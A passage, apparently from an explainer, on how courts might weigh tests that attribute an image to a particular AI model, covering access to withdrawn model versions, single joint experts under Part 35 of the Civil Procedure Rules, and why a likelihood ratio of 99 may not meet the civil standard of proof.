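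Both sides need access to the same version of the model. If a company has withdrawn the version in dispute, the other side's expert can't repeat the test, and a judge may reasonably give the result less weight or order the company to restore the model.

Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, English courts limit expert evidence to what they reasonably need to resolve the case, and an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. These rules might suit the tests quite well, because the court can direct the parties to use a single joint expert, who could fix the thresholds and controls before seeing the disputed item.

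An admissible test result may still not prove the case. In most civil cases in England and the United States, a claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than false. A match that multiplies the odds by 99 is enough only if the other evidence already made the claim more than 1% likely, which it might not if the picture could have come from any of thousands of models.
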